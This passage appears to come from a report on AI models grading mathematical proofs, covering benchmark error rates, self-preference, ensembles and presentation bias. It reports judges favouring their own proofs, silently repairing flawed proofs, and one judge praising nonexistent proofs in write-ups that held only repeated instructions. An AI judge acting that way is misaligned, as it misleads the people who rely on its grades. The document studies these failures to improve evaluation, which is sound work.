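In July 2026, Kong, Wu and colleagues tested newer models as judges in *AdvancedMathBench*. Their test set, VerifierBench, has 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. To find proofs that were hard to grade, they had a small model judge each candidate several times and kept those on which its verdicts varied. Experts then read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. The AI judges saw only the problem and the proof.

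| Judge | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.7% | 21.1% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.4% | 21.9% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 6.0% | 71.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.1% | 3.6% | 67.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.5% here and 87.7% in Naik and colleagues' test, with no reference solution in either. The mathematics here was more advanced and the prompts were different, but the selection of hard cases probably explains much of the gap. These error rates are a reasonable guide to difficult proofs but are too high for a typical batch. They also come from mid-2026 models, and later ones may do better.

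GPT-5.5 rejected more correct proofs than Claude Opus 4.8 but accepted fewer flawed ones. Opus might be preferable for screening proofs before an expert reads them, because it would discard few correct ones. GPT-5.5 would be better for someone relying on the accepted proofs, though it would still accept over a quarter of the flawed ones.

A judge can also reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. To check for this, Kong and colleagues had another model compare each judge's explanation with the experts' notes. This is a much easier task than grading, and the model agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but it rejected only 55.1% of them with an explanation that matched the experts'. So about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. These errors hardly affect a pass rate, but they matter a good deal to a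 student who wants to know what to fix.

Kong and colleagues also trained their own judge from a small model, using about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. The training rewarded good explanations as well as correct verdicts. On 94 held-out proofs, this judge, reading each proof once, accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs and rejected 77.0% of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% and rejected 80.0%. The test proofs came from the same collection as the training data, so the trained judge's advantage may be smaller on other collections.

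### How judges go wrong

AI judges often accept a false step by repeating it. Luong and colleagues give an example from a problem in which positive numbers x, y, z and t satisfy 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The solver correctly noted that x + y + z + t ≥ 4(xyzt)^(1/4), then wrongly "substituted" this into the condition to conclude that 8(xyzt)^(1/4) ≥ xyzt.

The sum is at least as large as each of two quantities, but we can't infer from this which of the two is larger. If x = 100 and the other three numbers are 1, the condition holds because 206 ≥ 100, but 8 times the fourth root of 100 is only about 25. ProofAutoGrader went through the same substitution and approved it, while the human grader gave the proof 0 points. Naik and colleagues found the same kind of failure in GPT-OSS-120B, which restated an invalid combination of inequalities and accepted it.

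Other judges repair the proof without saying so. Naik and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-OSS-120B supplied a missing justification and then passed the proof. With the flawed proof about p² − 1, a judge might add that the factors are consecutive even numbers, so one is a multiple of 4, and the result follows. That reasoning is correct, but it isn't in the proof. Mathematicians may also fill in a gap when they accept a short proof, but they can be told which gaps the solver has to fill. One prompt that Naik and colleagues tested instructs the judge to try to repair the proof and to fail it if it needs any repairs.

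A judge that checks a proof one line at a time will miss some errors. One problem in IMO-ProofBench asks for every strictly increasing function g from the real numbers onto the real numbers with g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. A solver assumed that g had the form ax + b, found that a = 5 and b = 0, and concluded that g(x) = 5x was the only solution. The answer and algebra are correct, but the solver skipped most of the problem, which is ruling out functions of any other form.

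Kong and colleagues found that 66% of GPT-5.5's false acceptances on VerifierBench involved errors in reasoning, such as circular arguments and unjustified leaps, and 22% involved errors in structure, such as incomplete arguments. They conclude that judges struggle to examine an argument as a whole. Ma and colleagues saw something similar when they inspected 50 proofs that their best judge, built on o3, had scored differently from the experts. The judge sometimes treated a broken reduction to a simpler case as a minor gap, or gave credit to a proof that followed the layout of the marking scheme but relied on a false central claim.

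AI judges can also be too strict. In a geometry problem from IMO-ProofBench, a solver used an approach that neither the reference solution nor the guidelines covered. The solver's main lemma was false as written because it left out the condition that a certain segment must keep a fixed slope. With that condition added, the lemma was easy to prove, and the rest of the argument was complete. The human grader gave the proof 6 points out of 7, while ProofAutoGrader gave it 0, citing its dependence on a false lemma.

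Of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections on VerifierBench, 94 came from excessive strictness. GPT-5.5 treated conventional omissions, equivalent formulations and harmless choices of notation as errors. The judge that Ma and colleagues inspected sometimes deducted points twice for one flaw, or penalised an early slip in an otherwise correct proof.

### Do judges favour their own proofs?

If a model gives extra credit to proofs by its own family, a company could improve its ranking just by supplying the judge. Ma and colleagues tested this with three models that acted as both solvers and judges. The table shows how many points each judge gave above or below the experts, on average, when it had the reference solution and marking scheme:

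| Judge | Proofs by o3 | Proofs by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proofs by DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.37 | +0.31 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.09 | +1.42 | +0.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.23 | +0.96 | +0.99 |

Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 graded their own proofs most generously, while o3 graded its own most harshly. But all three judges overrated Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's high grades for its own work are probably partly because its proofs are easy to overrate.

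We can allow for this by using o3 as a baseline. Gemini scored DeepSeek-R1's proofs 0.52 points higher than o3 did, but scored its own 1.11 points higher. The difference, about 0.6 points out of 7, is a better estimate of any favouritism. The same calculation for DeepSeek-R1, using Gemini's proofs for comparison, gives about 0.4 points.

Gonzalez and colleagues found much smaller effects on QEDBench. They estimated how much a judge's score rose when the solver came from the same model family, after adjusting for the experts' score and each judge's general strictness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect was −0.002 for Claude, −0.009 for GPT, −0.014 for DeepSeek and +0.033 for Gemini. Even Gemini's effect is only about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. Gonzalez and colleagues call these effects negligible, which they are compared with the judges' leniency in combinatorics.

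On ProofBench, each model graded its own proofs, while on QEDBench most judges graded proofs by another model in the same family. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro graded GPT-5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the only QEDBench judge that graded its own proofs, and also the only one with a positive effect. Together, the studies suggest that a judge may grade its own proofs somewhat generously but shows little bias toward proofs by other models in its family. This reading is tentative because it rests on one case of self-grading on QEDBench and three on ProofBench, one of which points the other way.

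A judge can be less accurate on its own proofs without being biased towards them. If a misconception led a model to make a mistake in a proof, the same misconception will probably lead it to miss the mistake when grading. On ProofBench, all three judges had their largest average errors on their own proofs, including o3, which marked them too low. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 correctly graded only 76.9% of its own proofs and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.4%, each judge's lowest accuracy. Of the four models tested, only Qwen3-235B didn't do worse on its own proofs.

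*TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 300 theorems from recent theoretical computer science papers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so repeating the check would rarely have raised a doubt. Verdicts on another model's proofs were more informative, favouring a correct proof over an incorrect one roughly 85 to 90% of the time.

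Unanimity alone doesn't prove that the model was wrong about its own work, and an AI grader rather than experts decided which of these proofs were correct. But whether the cause is favouritism or a shared blind spot, the judge should be a different model from the solver, preferably from a different family.

### Does a judge have to be able to solve the problem?

Judging a proof is often easier than solving the problem, because the solver has already found an argument. A judge can reject the flawed proof about p² − 1 by noticing that 12 is a multiple of 4 and 6, without knowing how to prove the theorem. But when a proof skips a difficult step, the judge may have to prove that step to know whether it is true. The First Proof referees spent a long time doing this for the unproved "fact" about matroids.

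Kong and colleagues tested how well 11 model configurations solved 31 doctoral-level problems and judged proofs of them. Solving skill had only a weak rank correlation, 0.21, with overall judging skill. Its correlation was 0.78 with rejecting invalid proofs for the right reasons and −0.49 with accepting valid ones. Better solvers caught more errors but tended to reject more valid proofs, and the two effects largely cancelled out in the overall score.

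IMO-GradingBench shows the same weak connection between solving problems and grading proofs. The version of Gemini Deep Think that reached gold-medal standard scored 65.7% when solving the advanced problems, compared with 20.5% for o3. When grading proofs for those problems, it chose the right category 50.2% of the time, slightly less often than o3. Its average error was slightly smaller, at 1.3 points compared with 1.4 for o3.

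These comparisons are between models, so a judge could still do worse on the problems it can't solve. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Krumdick and colleagues, who found that judges fail on questions they can't answer themselves.

Weaker models may also be able to find more errors than they usually report. Naik and colleagues searched for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. In all but a few of the proofs, the model found the right error with at least one of 12 prompts. But they had tuned the prompts on those same proofs, and the model found only 108 of the errors with even the strictest prompt alone. The result shows that the model can recognise most of these errors when something directs its attention to them, but doesn't show that it will do so in an ordinary reading.

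A reference proof can supply some of the reasoning a judge can't work out itself. Paparas and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, the published proof of each research-level theorem and had it grade other proofs of that theorem. A proof passed if the model accepted it in at least three of four readings. The model agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 proofs, half of which were correct. This figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the team improved the prompt with an automatic method, apparently using the same 100 proofs.

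Nobody has a reference proof for an open problem, so the 90% is weak evidence of how well AI judges grade new research. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), another collection of research-level problems in theoretical computer science, makes this point about its own judge, GPT-5.5, which sees only the statement and the proof. Its creators regraded the same submissions with Claude Opus 4.8, and one of them reviewed 10 of the accepted proofs. The second model and the ten expert readings are useful checks, but too few to establish an error rate for the collection's 398 problems.

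## Combining several AI verdicts

An AI judge may score the same proof differently on different readings, and two judges may disagree about it. An evaluator can therefore collect several verdicts on each proof by running one judge repeatedly, changing its prompt, or using models from different families. The evaluator then needs a rule for combining the verdicts into one grade.

Suppose five readings of a proof give scores of 7, 7, 7, 6 and 1, and the cut-off for a pass is 6:

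| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.6 | Fail |
| Median (the middle score) | 7 | Pass |
| Majority | 4 of 5 readings pass it | Pass |
| Unanimity | 4 of 5 readings pass it | Fail |
| Lowest score | 1 | Fail |

The median and the majority vote both discard the score of 1, which helps if that score was a slip but loses the correct verdict if that reading was the only one to find a real error.

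Combining verdicts can remove errors that vary from one reading to the next, but it can't remove errors that all the readings share.

### Repeating one judge

When an evaluator averages k readings by one judge,

expected squared error = S + R/k,

where R is the part of the error that varies randomly between readings and S is the part that every reading repeats. More readings shrink only the second term.

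Ma and colleagues measured the benefit on ProofBench by running o3 five times with the reference solution and marking scheme:

| | Mean absolute error | Within one point of experts | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical single run | 0.98 | 75.5% | 0.51 |
| Mean of five runs | 0.94 | 69.7% | 0.58 |
| Median of five runs | 0.93 | 77.7% | 0.54 |

The mean ranked proofs best, but it was within one point of the experts' score less often than a single run was, because one outlying score can pull the mean away from the rest. In the example above, if the experts gave the proof 7, the median matches their score and the mean is 1.4 points too low. The median is therefore better for awarding marks, and the mean is better for ranking.

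Both gains in accuracy are small. Averaging lowered o3's root mean square error, which gives large misses extra weight, from 1.27 to 1.17. If the runs' errors had been independent, it would have fallen to about 0.57. With these figures, the formula suggests that about four-fifths of o3's squared error was the same in every run, though this estimate is rough because the study calculates errors separately for each problem. The reference and marking scheme had improved o3's accuracy far more than the four extra runs did.

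Noisier judges gain more. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, which tested three judges on 90 human-graded proofs, also gives the correlation for each judge separately:

| Judge | Correlation with human grades |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, one reading | 0.56 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, mean of five readings | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one reading | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one reading | 0.77 |
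| Equal-weighted mean of the three judges | 0.80 |

The rise in correlation from 0.56 to 0.73 implies that two Nemotron readings of the same proof correlated with each other at only about 0.5, so much of Nemotron's error was random. Adding the Gemini judges raised the correlation further because their errors partly differed from Nemotron's, but the final increase from 0.77 to 0.80 could be chance in a sample of 90 proofs.

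Nemotron also made an error that repeated grading could not fix. When the researchers used the judges to score new AI-written proofs, some write-ups contained no mathematics, only tens of thousands of characters of repeated instructions. Nemotron gave these 7 out of 7 on all five readings, and its explanations praised complete proofs that did not exist. The Gemini judges usually gave them 0, but the average was still above 2. The 90 test proofs included no such write-ups, so the test had not revealed the problem.

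An added rule used Gemini 3.1 Pro's score alone when Nemotron gave the highest score and the three judges' scores differed by at least 4 points. It applied to 53 of 7,199 attempts. Taking the median of the three scores would also have given 0 to a write-up scored 7, 0 and 0.

### Varying the prompt

A different prompt can direct a judge's attention to errors it would otherwise miss. Naik and colleagues built an ensemble, a set of verdicts combined by a fixed rule, from 12 calls to one model. Five calls use the same general grading prompt. The other seven ask the judge to:

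- find the first faulty step
- search sceptically for a serious flaw
- compare what the proof establishes with what the problem asks
- list every claim and rate its importance
- check the conditions of every theorem used
- apply different standards to different branches of mathematics
- check that arguments in number theory and combinatorics cover every case

The proof passes if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

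The flawed proof about p² − 1 shows how a special prompt can help. The proof assumes that a number divisible by both 4 and 6 is divisible by their product. A judge told to state the conditions of every rule might point out that this one requires the two divisors to have no common factor. But the proof fails only if at least five of the twelve calls reject it, so that judge's objection isn't enough on its own.

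Claude Code, an AI coding agent, refined the prompts and the voting rule by testing them with GPT-OSS-120B on 200 graded proofs. Naik and colleagues then used 400 others to choose the best version. The ensemble also improved the three other open models they tested. They report gains of up to 9.1 points in balanced accuracy and 15.9 points in self-consistency. These figures are apparently averages over the three collections, because Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose by 9.7 points on ProofBench alone, from 75.5% to 85.2%. Its self-consistency there rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The reported gains may be slightly too high, since some of the proofs used for tuning were also in the final evaluation.

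Two comparisons suggest that the variety of prompts mattered. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times did worse than the ensemble on both measures, even with the voting threshold chosen afterwards to give it the best results.

Repeating the same call to an AI judge may not make the verdict stable. Suppose a proof passes if at least 8 of 12 calls accept it. A proof that the judge accepts 90% of the time will pass more than 99% of the time. But a proof that it accepts two times in three will pass only 63% of the time, so the final verdict will often change between runs. Using different prompts can help with such proofs if the judge gives a clear verdict under most of the prompts.

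An evaluator could spend the extra money that twelve calls cost on letting the judge reason for longer in a single call. On a sample of 400 proofs, the ensemble without extended reasoning generally did better than a single call with it. The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which had higher balanced accuracy with the single extended-reasoning call.

### Mixing models

Grayzel tested a panel of three cheap open models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Each judge had a reference solution and a general four-level rubric, but no marking scheme for the specific problem. A score of 6 or 7 counted as a pass, and the human graders had passed 341 proofs and failed 659.

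In the table, precision is the share of proofs accepted by the judge that the humans also passed, and recall is the share of proofs the humans passed that the judge also accepted. The error counts follow from these rates.

| Judge or rule | Precision | Recall | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.5% | 81.2% | 63 | 64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.6% | 88.9% | 120 | 38 |
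| Gemma-4-31B | 64.0% | 95.3% | 183 | 16 |
| Majority | 74.4% | 91.2% | 107 | 30 |
| Unanimity | 85.5% | 77.7% | 45 | 76 |

Requiring unanimity to accept a proof, instead of a majority vote, would remove 62 false acceptances and add 46 false rejections. That is a good trade for someone who plans to build on the accepted proofs, but a teacher might prefer the majority vote to avoid failing 46 more correct answers.

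Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity during the analysis, then predicted that it would be the most accurate rule on 600 proofs not yet used for exploration. Unanimity and the majority vote each agreed with the humans on 87.3% of these proofs. Unanimity again had higher precision (86.1% versus 77.6%) and lower recall (78.3% versus 92.3%), so the trade-off between precision and recall is better established than any advantage in overall accuracy.

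Which judge or combination works best also depends on the collection of proofs. DeepSeek had the highest kappa of the three judges on IMO-GradingBench and the lowest on ProofBench, while Gemma went from lowest to highest. Because DeepSeek rejected so many correct proofs on ProofBench, the unanimous panel accepted only 58.5% of them, compared with 81.9% for the majority vote. An evaluator should therefore test a voting rule on graded proofs similar to the ones it will be used on.

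A third judge may add very little. On IMO-GradingBench, when a proof already had to pass both DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, requiring Gemma to pass it too changed the verdict on only one of the 1,000 proofs. Gemma was so lenient that it almost never failed a proof the other two had passed.

The panel was much cheaper than the leading models it was compared with. Here are the results for 200 of the proofs, with prices from May 2026:

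| Judge | Agreement with humans | Cost of 200 gradings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
| Majority of three cheap judges | 85.5% | $1.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | 84.0% | $7.07 |

This comparison is good evidence for using cheap judges on contest proofs with known solutions, but weak evidence about grading new research. All the judges had reference solutions, which may have helped the cheap ones most. Naik and colleagues found that, without a reference, small models were up to about 10 points behind the leading ones in balanced accuracy. The expensive models also graded only these 200 proofs, once each, so their variation between runs is unknown. The GPT-OSS figure was the best of its four runs, which averaged 85.1%.

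Repeating one cheap model can be a good alternative to a mixed panel. When Grayzel accepted a proof only if GPT-OSS passed it in three separate runs, agreement on the 200 proofs rose to 88.8%, from an average of 85.1% for single runs. A majority vote over the same three runs scored 84.7%, slightly below that average. GPT-OSS tended to accept too many proofs, but it accepted some of the flawed ones only in some runs, so requiring three passes could filter those out.

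### Errors the judges share

On IMO-GradingBench, DeepSeek wrongly passed about 9.5% of the 659 failed proofs, GPT-OSS about 18% and Gemma about 28%. If their errors were independent, the chance of all three passing the same failed proof would be

0.095 × 0.18 × 0.28 ≈ 0.005,

or about 3 of the 659 proofs. The actual number was 45. The same calculation for the other errors gives:

| | Expected if errors were independent | Actual |
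|---|---|---|
| False acceptances, unanimity | 3 | 45 |
| False acceptances, majority | 56 | 107 |
| False rejections, unanimity | 106 | 76 |
| False rejections, majority | 11 | 30 |

Overlapping errors increase both false acceptances and false rejections under a majority vote. When acceptance must be unanimous, they increase false acceptances but reduce false rejections, because several judges often reject the same correct proofs instead of each rejecting different ones.

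Judges' errors can overlap even if the judges share no bias, because some proofs are harder to grade than others. Suppose 80 of 100 flawed proofs contain obvious errors that no judge misses. The other 20 contain subtle errors, and each judge independently misses each one half the time. On average, three judges will all pass an eighth of those 20 proofs, which is 2.5% of the flawed proofs. Each judge passes 10% of the flawed proofs, so multiplying the three judges' rates would give only 0.1%.

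The scoring scale caused some of the overlap in the judges' errors on IMO-GradingBench. Of the 45 proofs that all three judges wrongly passed, 32 had human grades of 4 or 5. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, so a proof they rated as mostly right had to get a 1 or a 6. Allowing scores of 4 and 5 might prevent some of these errors. The other 13 proofs, with human grades of 3 or below, still far outnumber the 3 false acceptances predicted for the whole collection.

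The only safe way to find out how often a panel of AI judges is wrong is to run the whole panel on proofs that experts have graded. Evaluators should never estimate it by multiplying the judges' individual error rates.

### The jury for USAMO 2026

MathArena used a panel to grade AI solutions to the 2026 USAMO. As *Beyond Benchmarks* describes, the process had five steps:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and the team revised most of them substantially.
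2. Gemini rewrote every proof in a standard format without changing the mathematics, to reduce bias from differences in presentation.
3. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each graded the proof, and could run code to check calculations.
4. If their scores were close, the lowest became the grade. Otherwise, each judge saw all three evaluations and tried to reconcile them, and the lowest revised score became the grade.
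5. The team reviewed every solution by hand.

The team chose the lowest score because AI judges tend to grade too generously. They had intended "close" to mean within one point, but a bug in the code allowed two. They recommend using one point in future.

The table gives each solver's score as a percentage of full marks, according to each judge and after human review:

| Solver | GPT-5.4 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Jury | After human review |
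|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0 | 66.1 | 58.9 | 46.4 | 47.0 |

Human review left GPT-5.4's total unchanged and raised the other two by 0.6 percentage points each. With four attempts at each of six problems, 0.6 percentage points is a net change of one point out of 168. The reviewers gave almost every proof the same score as the jury, so few changes to individual proofs could have cancelled out in these totals.

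This close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers could read the judges' explanations. For the two geometry problems, which had pages of algebra, the reviewers also assumed that the three judges had together found every relevant fault, so they would not have caught an error that all three missed.

Neither Gemini nor Claude clearly favoured its own proofs. Gemini overrated its own by 11.3 percentage points and Claude overrated its own by 11.9, but Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by 19.1. Weaker solvers leave more room for overrating, so it is fairer to compare what share of the credit that proofs should have lost was wrongly awarded by each judge. Claude awarded about 22% of that credit on its own proofs and 23% on Gemini's, which suggests no favouritism. Gemini awarded about 44% on its own and 36% on Claude's, a small difference that could have other causes.

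It is also unclear whether the jury improved on its best member. The jury's totals were slightly further from the reviewed scores than those of GPT-5.4 alone. GPT-5.4 matched the reviewed scores for the other two solvers exactly and was 0.6 points too high for its own proofs, while the jury was exact for GPT-5.4's proofs but 0.6 points too low for each of the other two solvers. *Beyond Benchmarks* does not test the effect of the panel separately from that of the standard formatting or the code. A panel still has the advantage that nobody has to know in advance which judge will be the most accurate.

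### Rejecting a proof if any reading finds an error

Pessimistic verification accepts a proof only if every reading accepts it, because a single fatal error makes a proof wrong however many readings miss it. The rule is the same as unanimity, but an evaluator can apply it to many readings by one model and choose the number to suit the purpose. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* runs its verifier k times and measures how the errors change as k increases.

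Suppose each reading has a 40% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof and a 5% chance of seeing an error in a correct one. If the readings are independent, a flawed proof gets through with probability 0.6ᵏ, and a correct one with probability 0.95ᵏ:

| Readings | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 4 | 13% | 19% |
| 8 | 2% | 34% |

Real judges won't do this well, because they can't detect some errors at all. If a judge could never detect the error in a fifth of the flawed proofs, false acceptance would stay above 20% however many readings it made, while false rejection would keep rising. It is therefore best to choose k using a set of graded proofs, increasing it until additional readings catch few new errors.

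Failing a proof whenever any prompt objects works badly when the prompts are designed to be strict. Naik and colleagues tuned 12 error-finding prompts before building their ensemble, and some of them rejected as many as 37.3% of correct proofs. The rule would have failed far too many correct proofs, so the team rewrote the prompts and required only 8 approvals out of 12.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) describes a more efficient method than repeatedly reading the whole proof. The judge checks the complete argument, then each half, then each quarter, and so on, stopping as soon as it finds an error. Three rounds take at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks, and n rounds take at most 2ⁿ − 1. A minimum length keeps the pieces from becoming too small to judge. This was the most efficient of the three versions tested and had the highest peak performance.

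Starting with the whole proof makes sense because a judge that sees only part of an argument can't check whether the proof covers every case. The later rounds, like line-by-line checking, could reject a correct proof for omitting a justification that appears elsewhere in the text.

### Grading in stages

Instead of combining separate verdicts, an evaluator can have each call build on the one before. Ma and colleagues tested a two-stage version in which a judge first decides whether the proof is correct and lists its main errors, then uses that assessment to choose a score from 0 to 7. The judges had the reference solution and marking scheme throughout. The table gives the mean absolute error, followed by the signed bias in brackets:

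| Judge | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.07 (−0.10) |
| o4-mini | 1.37 (+0.76) | 1.25 (+0.32) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.36 (+0.73) | 1.30 (+0.53) |

Grading in stages helped the two weaker judges, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but made the strongest, o3, worse. Listing the errors first lowered the average score each of the three judges gave, which would help o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 because they had been too generous. Strict instructions had much the same effect on o4-mini and o3. But o3 also became worse at ranking proofs of the same problem, with Kendall's tau falling from 0.50 to 0.44, so the change in leniency doesn't fully explain its decline.

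In a three-stage version, the judge graded the proof, criticised its own assessment and then gave a final score. The self-criticism lowered o3's mean absolute error from 1.11 to 1.06 but raised o4-mini's from 1.40 to 1.43. The final stage changed neither by more than 0.01. The gains were probably small partly because each stage starts from the same model's earlier judgment, so an error missed in the first reading can easily go unnoticed in the later ones.

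## Testing whether polished but wrong proofs fool the grader

A grader may pass a wrong proof because the error is hard to see, or because the presentation makes the proof look more trustworthy than it is. Three features of presentation could have the second effect, and people often confuse them. Fluent style is smooth prose and tidy notation. Proof-like structure is the use of lemmas, cases and a conclusion where a reader expects them. A claim of authority is a statement that somebody reliable wrote or approved the argument. A grader may resist one of these and be misled by another.

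The flawed proof that 24 divides p² − 1 was already fluent. Here is the same argument with more structure:

> *Setup.* Let p be a prime greater than 3, and write p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1). *Lemma 1.* The product is a multiple of 4. *Proof.* Both factors are even. *Lemma 2.* The product is a multiple of 6. *Proof.* One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it is not p. The factor that is a multiple of 3 is also even. *Conclusion.* By Lemmas 1 and 2, 4 × 6 = 24 divides p² − 1.

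Both lemmas are true and their proofs are complete. The error is in the last line, which looks routine, so a grader who checks the lemmas and skims the conclusion will miss it. Putting a famous number theorist's name at the top would make the proof seem more authoritative without changing the mathematics.

### Does a famous name persuade mathematicians?

The earlier interviews about proofs by students and colleagues couldn't isolate the effect of the author. In *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) avoided this problem by telling a random half of their participants who the author was. In their first experiment, 190 mathematicians and 194 undergraduates read three arguments and rated how persuasive they found each one, from 0 to 100%.

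Naming Timothy Gowers as the source of an informal argument about the digits of π raised its ratings by 8 points on average. Naming J. E. Littlewood as the source of a visual argument raised mathematicians' ratings by 17 points but had no significant effect on the ratings of students, many of whom commented that a picture is not a proof. Naming a textbook as the source of a proof by induction had no significant effect on either group.

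Because a textbook might carry less weight than two famous mathematicians, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos replaced the induction proof with a harder one by George Pólya in a second experiment with 71 mathematicians. Its ratings were high and almost identical with and without his name. A third experiment, with 214 mathematicians, used clearer instructions and again found an effect for the informal and visual arguments. For the induction proof, the difference fell just short of statistical significance, so a small effect on formal proofs remains possible.

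Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that an author's authority influences readers only if they still have doubts after reading the proof. A short, complete proof leaves little doubt, so the author's name hardly matters. If they are right, names should matter most in long proofs with steps that the grader can't confirm or refute. They mention Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture as a possible example, but a proof that complex may be impractical for an experiment.

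None of the three experiments included a wrong proof, so they don't show that a famous name causes false acceptances. It can also be reasonable to believe a claim more firmly because an expert supports it. Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that some mathematicians sometimes become highly convinced of a claim on authority, and that they are sometimes not fully convinced by proofs they have read. But a grader has to decide whether the written argument proves the claim, and the author's name doesn't help with that. Hiding names takes little effort and removes the risk that they influence the grade.

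Presentation can also persuade people when no name is attached to the argument. *On the persuasiveness of visual arguments in mathematics* (Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, 2009) found that both mathematicians and students rated visual arguments significantly more persuasive when a passage of text described the picture. The text may have helped them follow the argument, so this isn't necessarily a bias.

### Dense notation and AI judges

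An AI judge usually sees a proof in LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether judges favour proofs with more LaTeX by correlating the judges' scores with each proof's LaTeX density, a rough guide to how mathematical the proof looks. The correlation was 0.169 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.157 for Llama 4 Maverick, both highly significant. For GPT-5.2 Pro it was −0.036, which is consistent with zero.

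The two positive correlations are weak, and squaring them shows that density accounts for less than 3% of the variation in either judge's scores. A correlation also can't show that the notation deceived the judge, though Gonzalez and colleagues interpret these as signs of "proof by intimidation". Suppose half the proofs are dense and half are plain, and the experts pass 60% of the dense ones and 40% of the plain ones. The scores of a judge that always agreed with the experts would then have a correlation of 0.2 with density.

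Dense proofs may well be better on average. The solvers did best in subjects with a lot of calculation, such as differential equations, and those proofs probably contain more formulas. Conversely, if dense proofs were worse on average, a judge could favour them and its scores could still have zero correlation with density.

Comparing the judges is more informative, because they all graded the same collection. If dense proofs had deserved higher scores, GPT-5.2 Pro should have given them higher scores too, since its average score was the closest to the experts'. Qwen and Llama therefore probably did reward dense notation or something that accompanies it, such as length or a particular solver's style. To find out which, an evaluator could compare dense and plain proofs that the experts scored equally. Llama's high false acceptance rate doesn't show why it passes flawed proofs, although Gonzalez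 and colleagues also cite that rate as evidence that it rewards authoritative-looking LaTeX.

Persuasive wording also raised wrong solutions' scores by up to 8% on average in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), but the study tested older judges and mostly used calculation problems instead of proofs.

A terse style can hide errors as well as a dense one can. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had an experienced evaluator compare proofs by several small models. The evaluator found that Nomos-1's concise, direct style could read elegantly but made mistakes harder to detect. Proofs by Qwen3-4B often had obvious flaws, such as circular reasoning.

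### Proofs that look like the marking scheme

As noted earlier, the best judge that Ma and colleagues tested sometimes rewarded proofs that followed the marking scheme's layout but relied on a false central claim. This judge, ProofGrader, takes the median of five readings by o3. Ma and colleagues describe three overrated proofs from the Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad:

- In a proof by o3, several correct manipulations led up to a wrong version of the key condition. The proof then claimed that a whole range of values satisfied the condition, which was false.
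- A proof by DeepSeek-R1 reduced the problem to a simpler one by claiming that a certain expression is never negative. Counterexamples show that it can be, so the reduction collapses.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro built an elaborate argument around a "height function" but never checked that certain paths do not cross, which the proof requires.

The solvers had not seen the marking schemes. But a scheme usually follows a standard solution, so an attempt that takes the same approach will resemble it whether or not the attempt is correct. The judge has to distinguish a proof that establishes each checkpoint from one that only states it. This is another reason to follow Chen's advice on wording the items.

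These examples don't show how often structure misleads the judge, because Ma and colleagues inspected only proofs that the judge had misgraded. Many correctly graded proofs may have had the same features. ProofGrader also wasn't lenient overall, since it scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% of proofs more than a point too low.

A judge looks more accurate when the wrong proofs are obviously wrong. Ma and colleagues also tested ProofGrader on proofs by two small models, about 70% of which deserved zero points. Its mean absolute error was 0.43 points, versus 0.93 on proofs by the stronger models. An evaluator who plans to grade a strong solver should therefore test the judge on wrong proofs from that solver or one about as good.

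### Proofs of false statements

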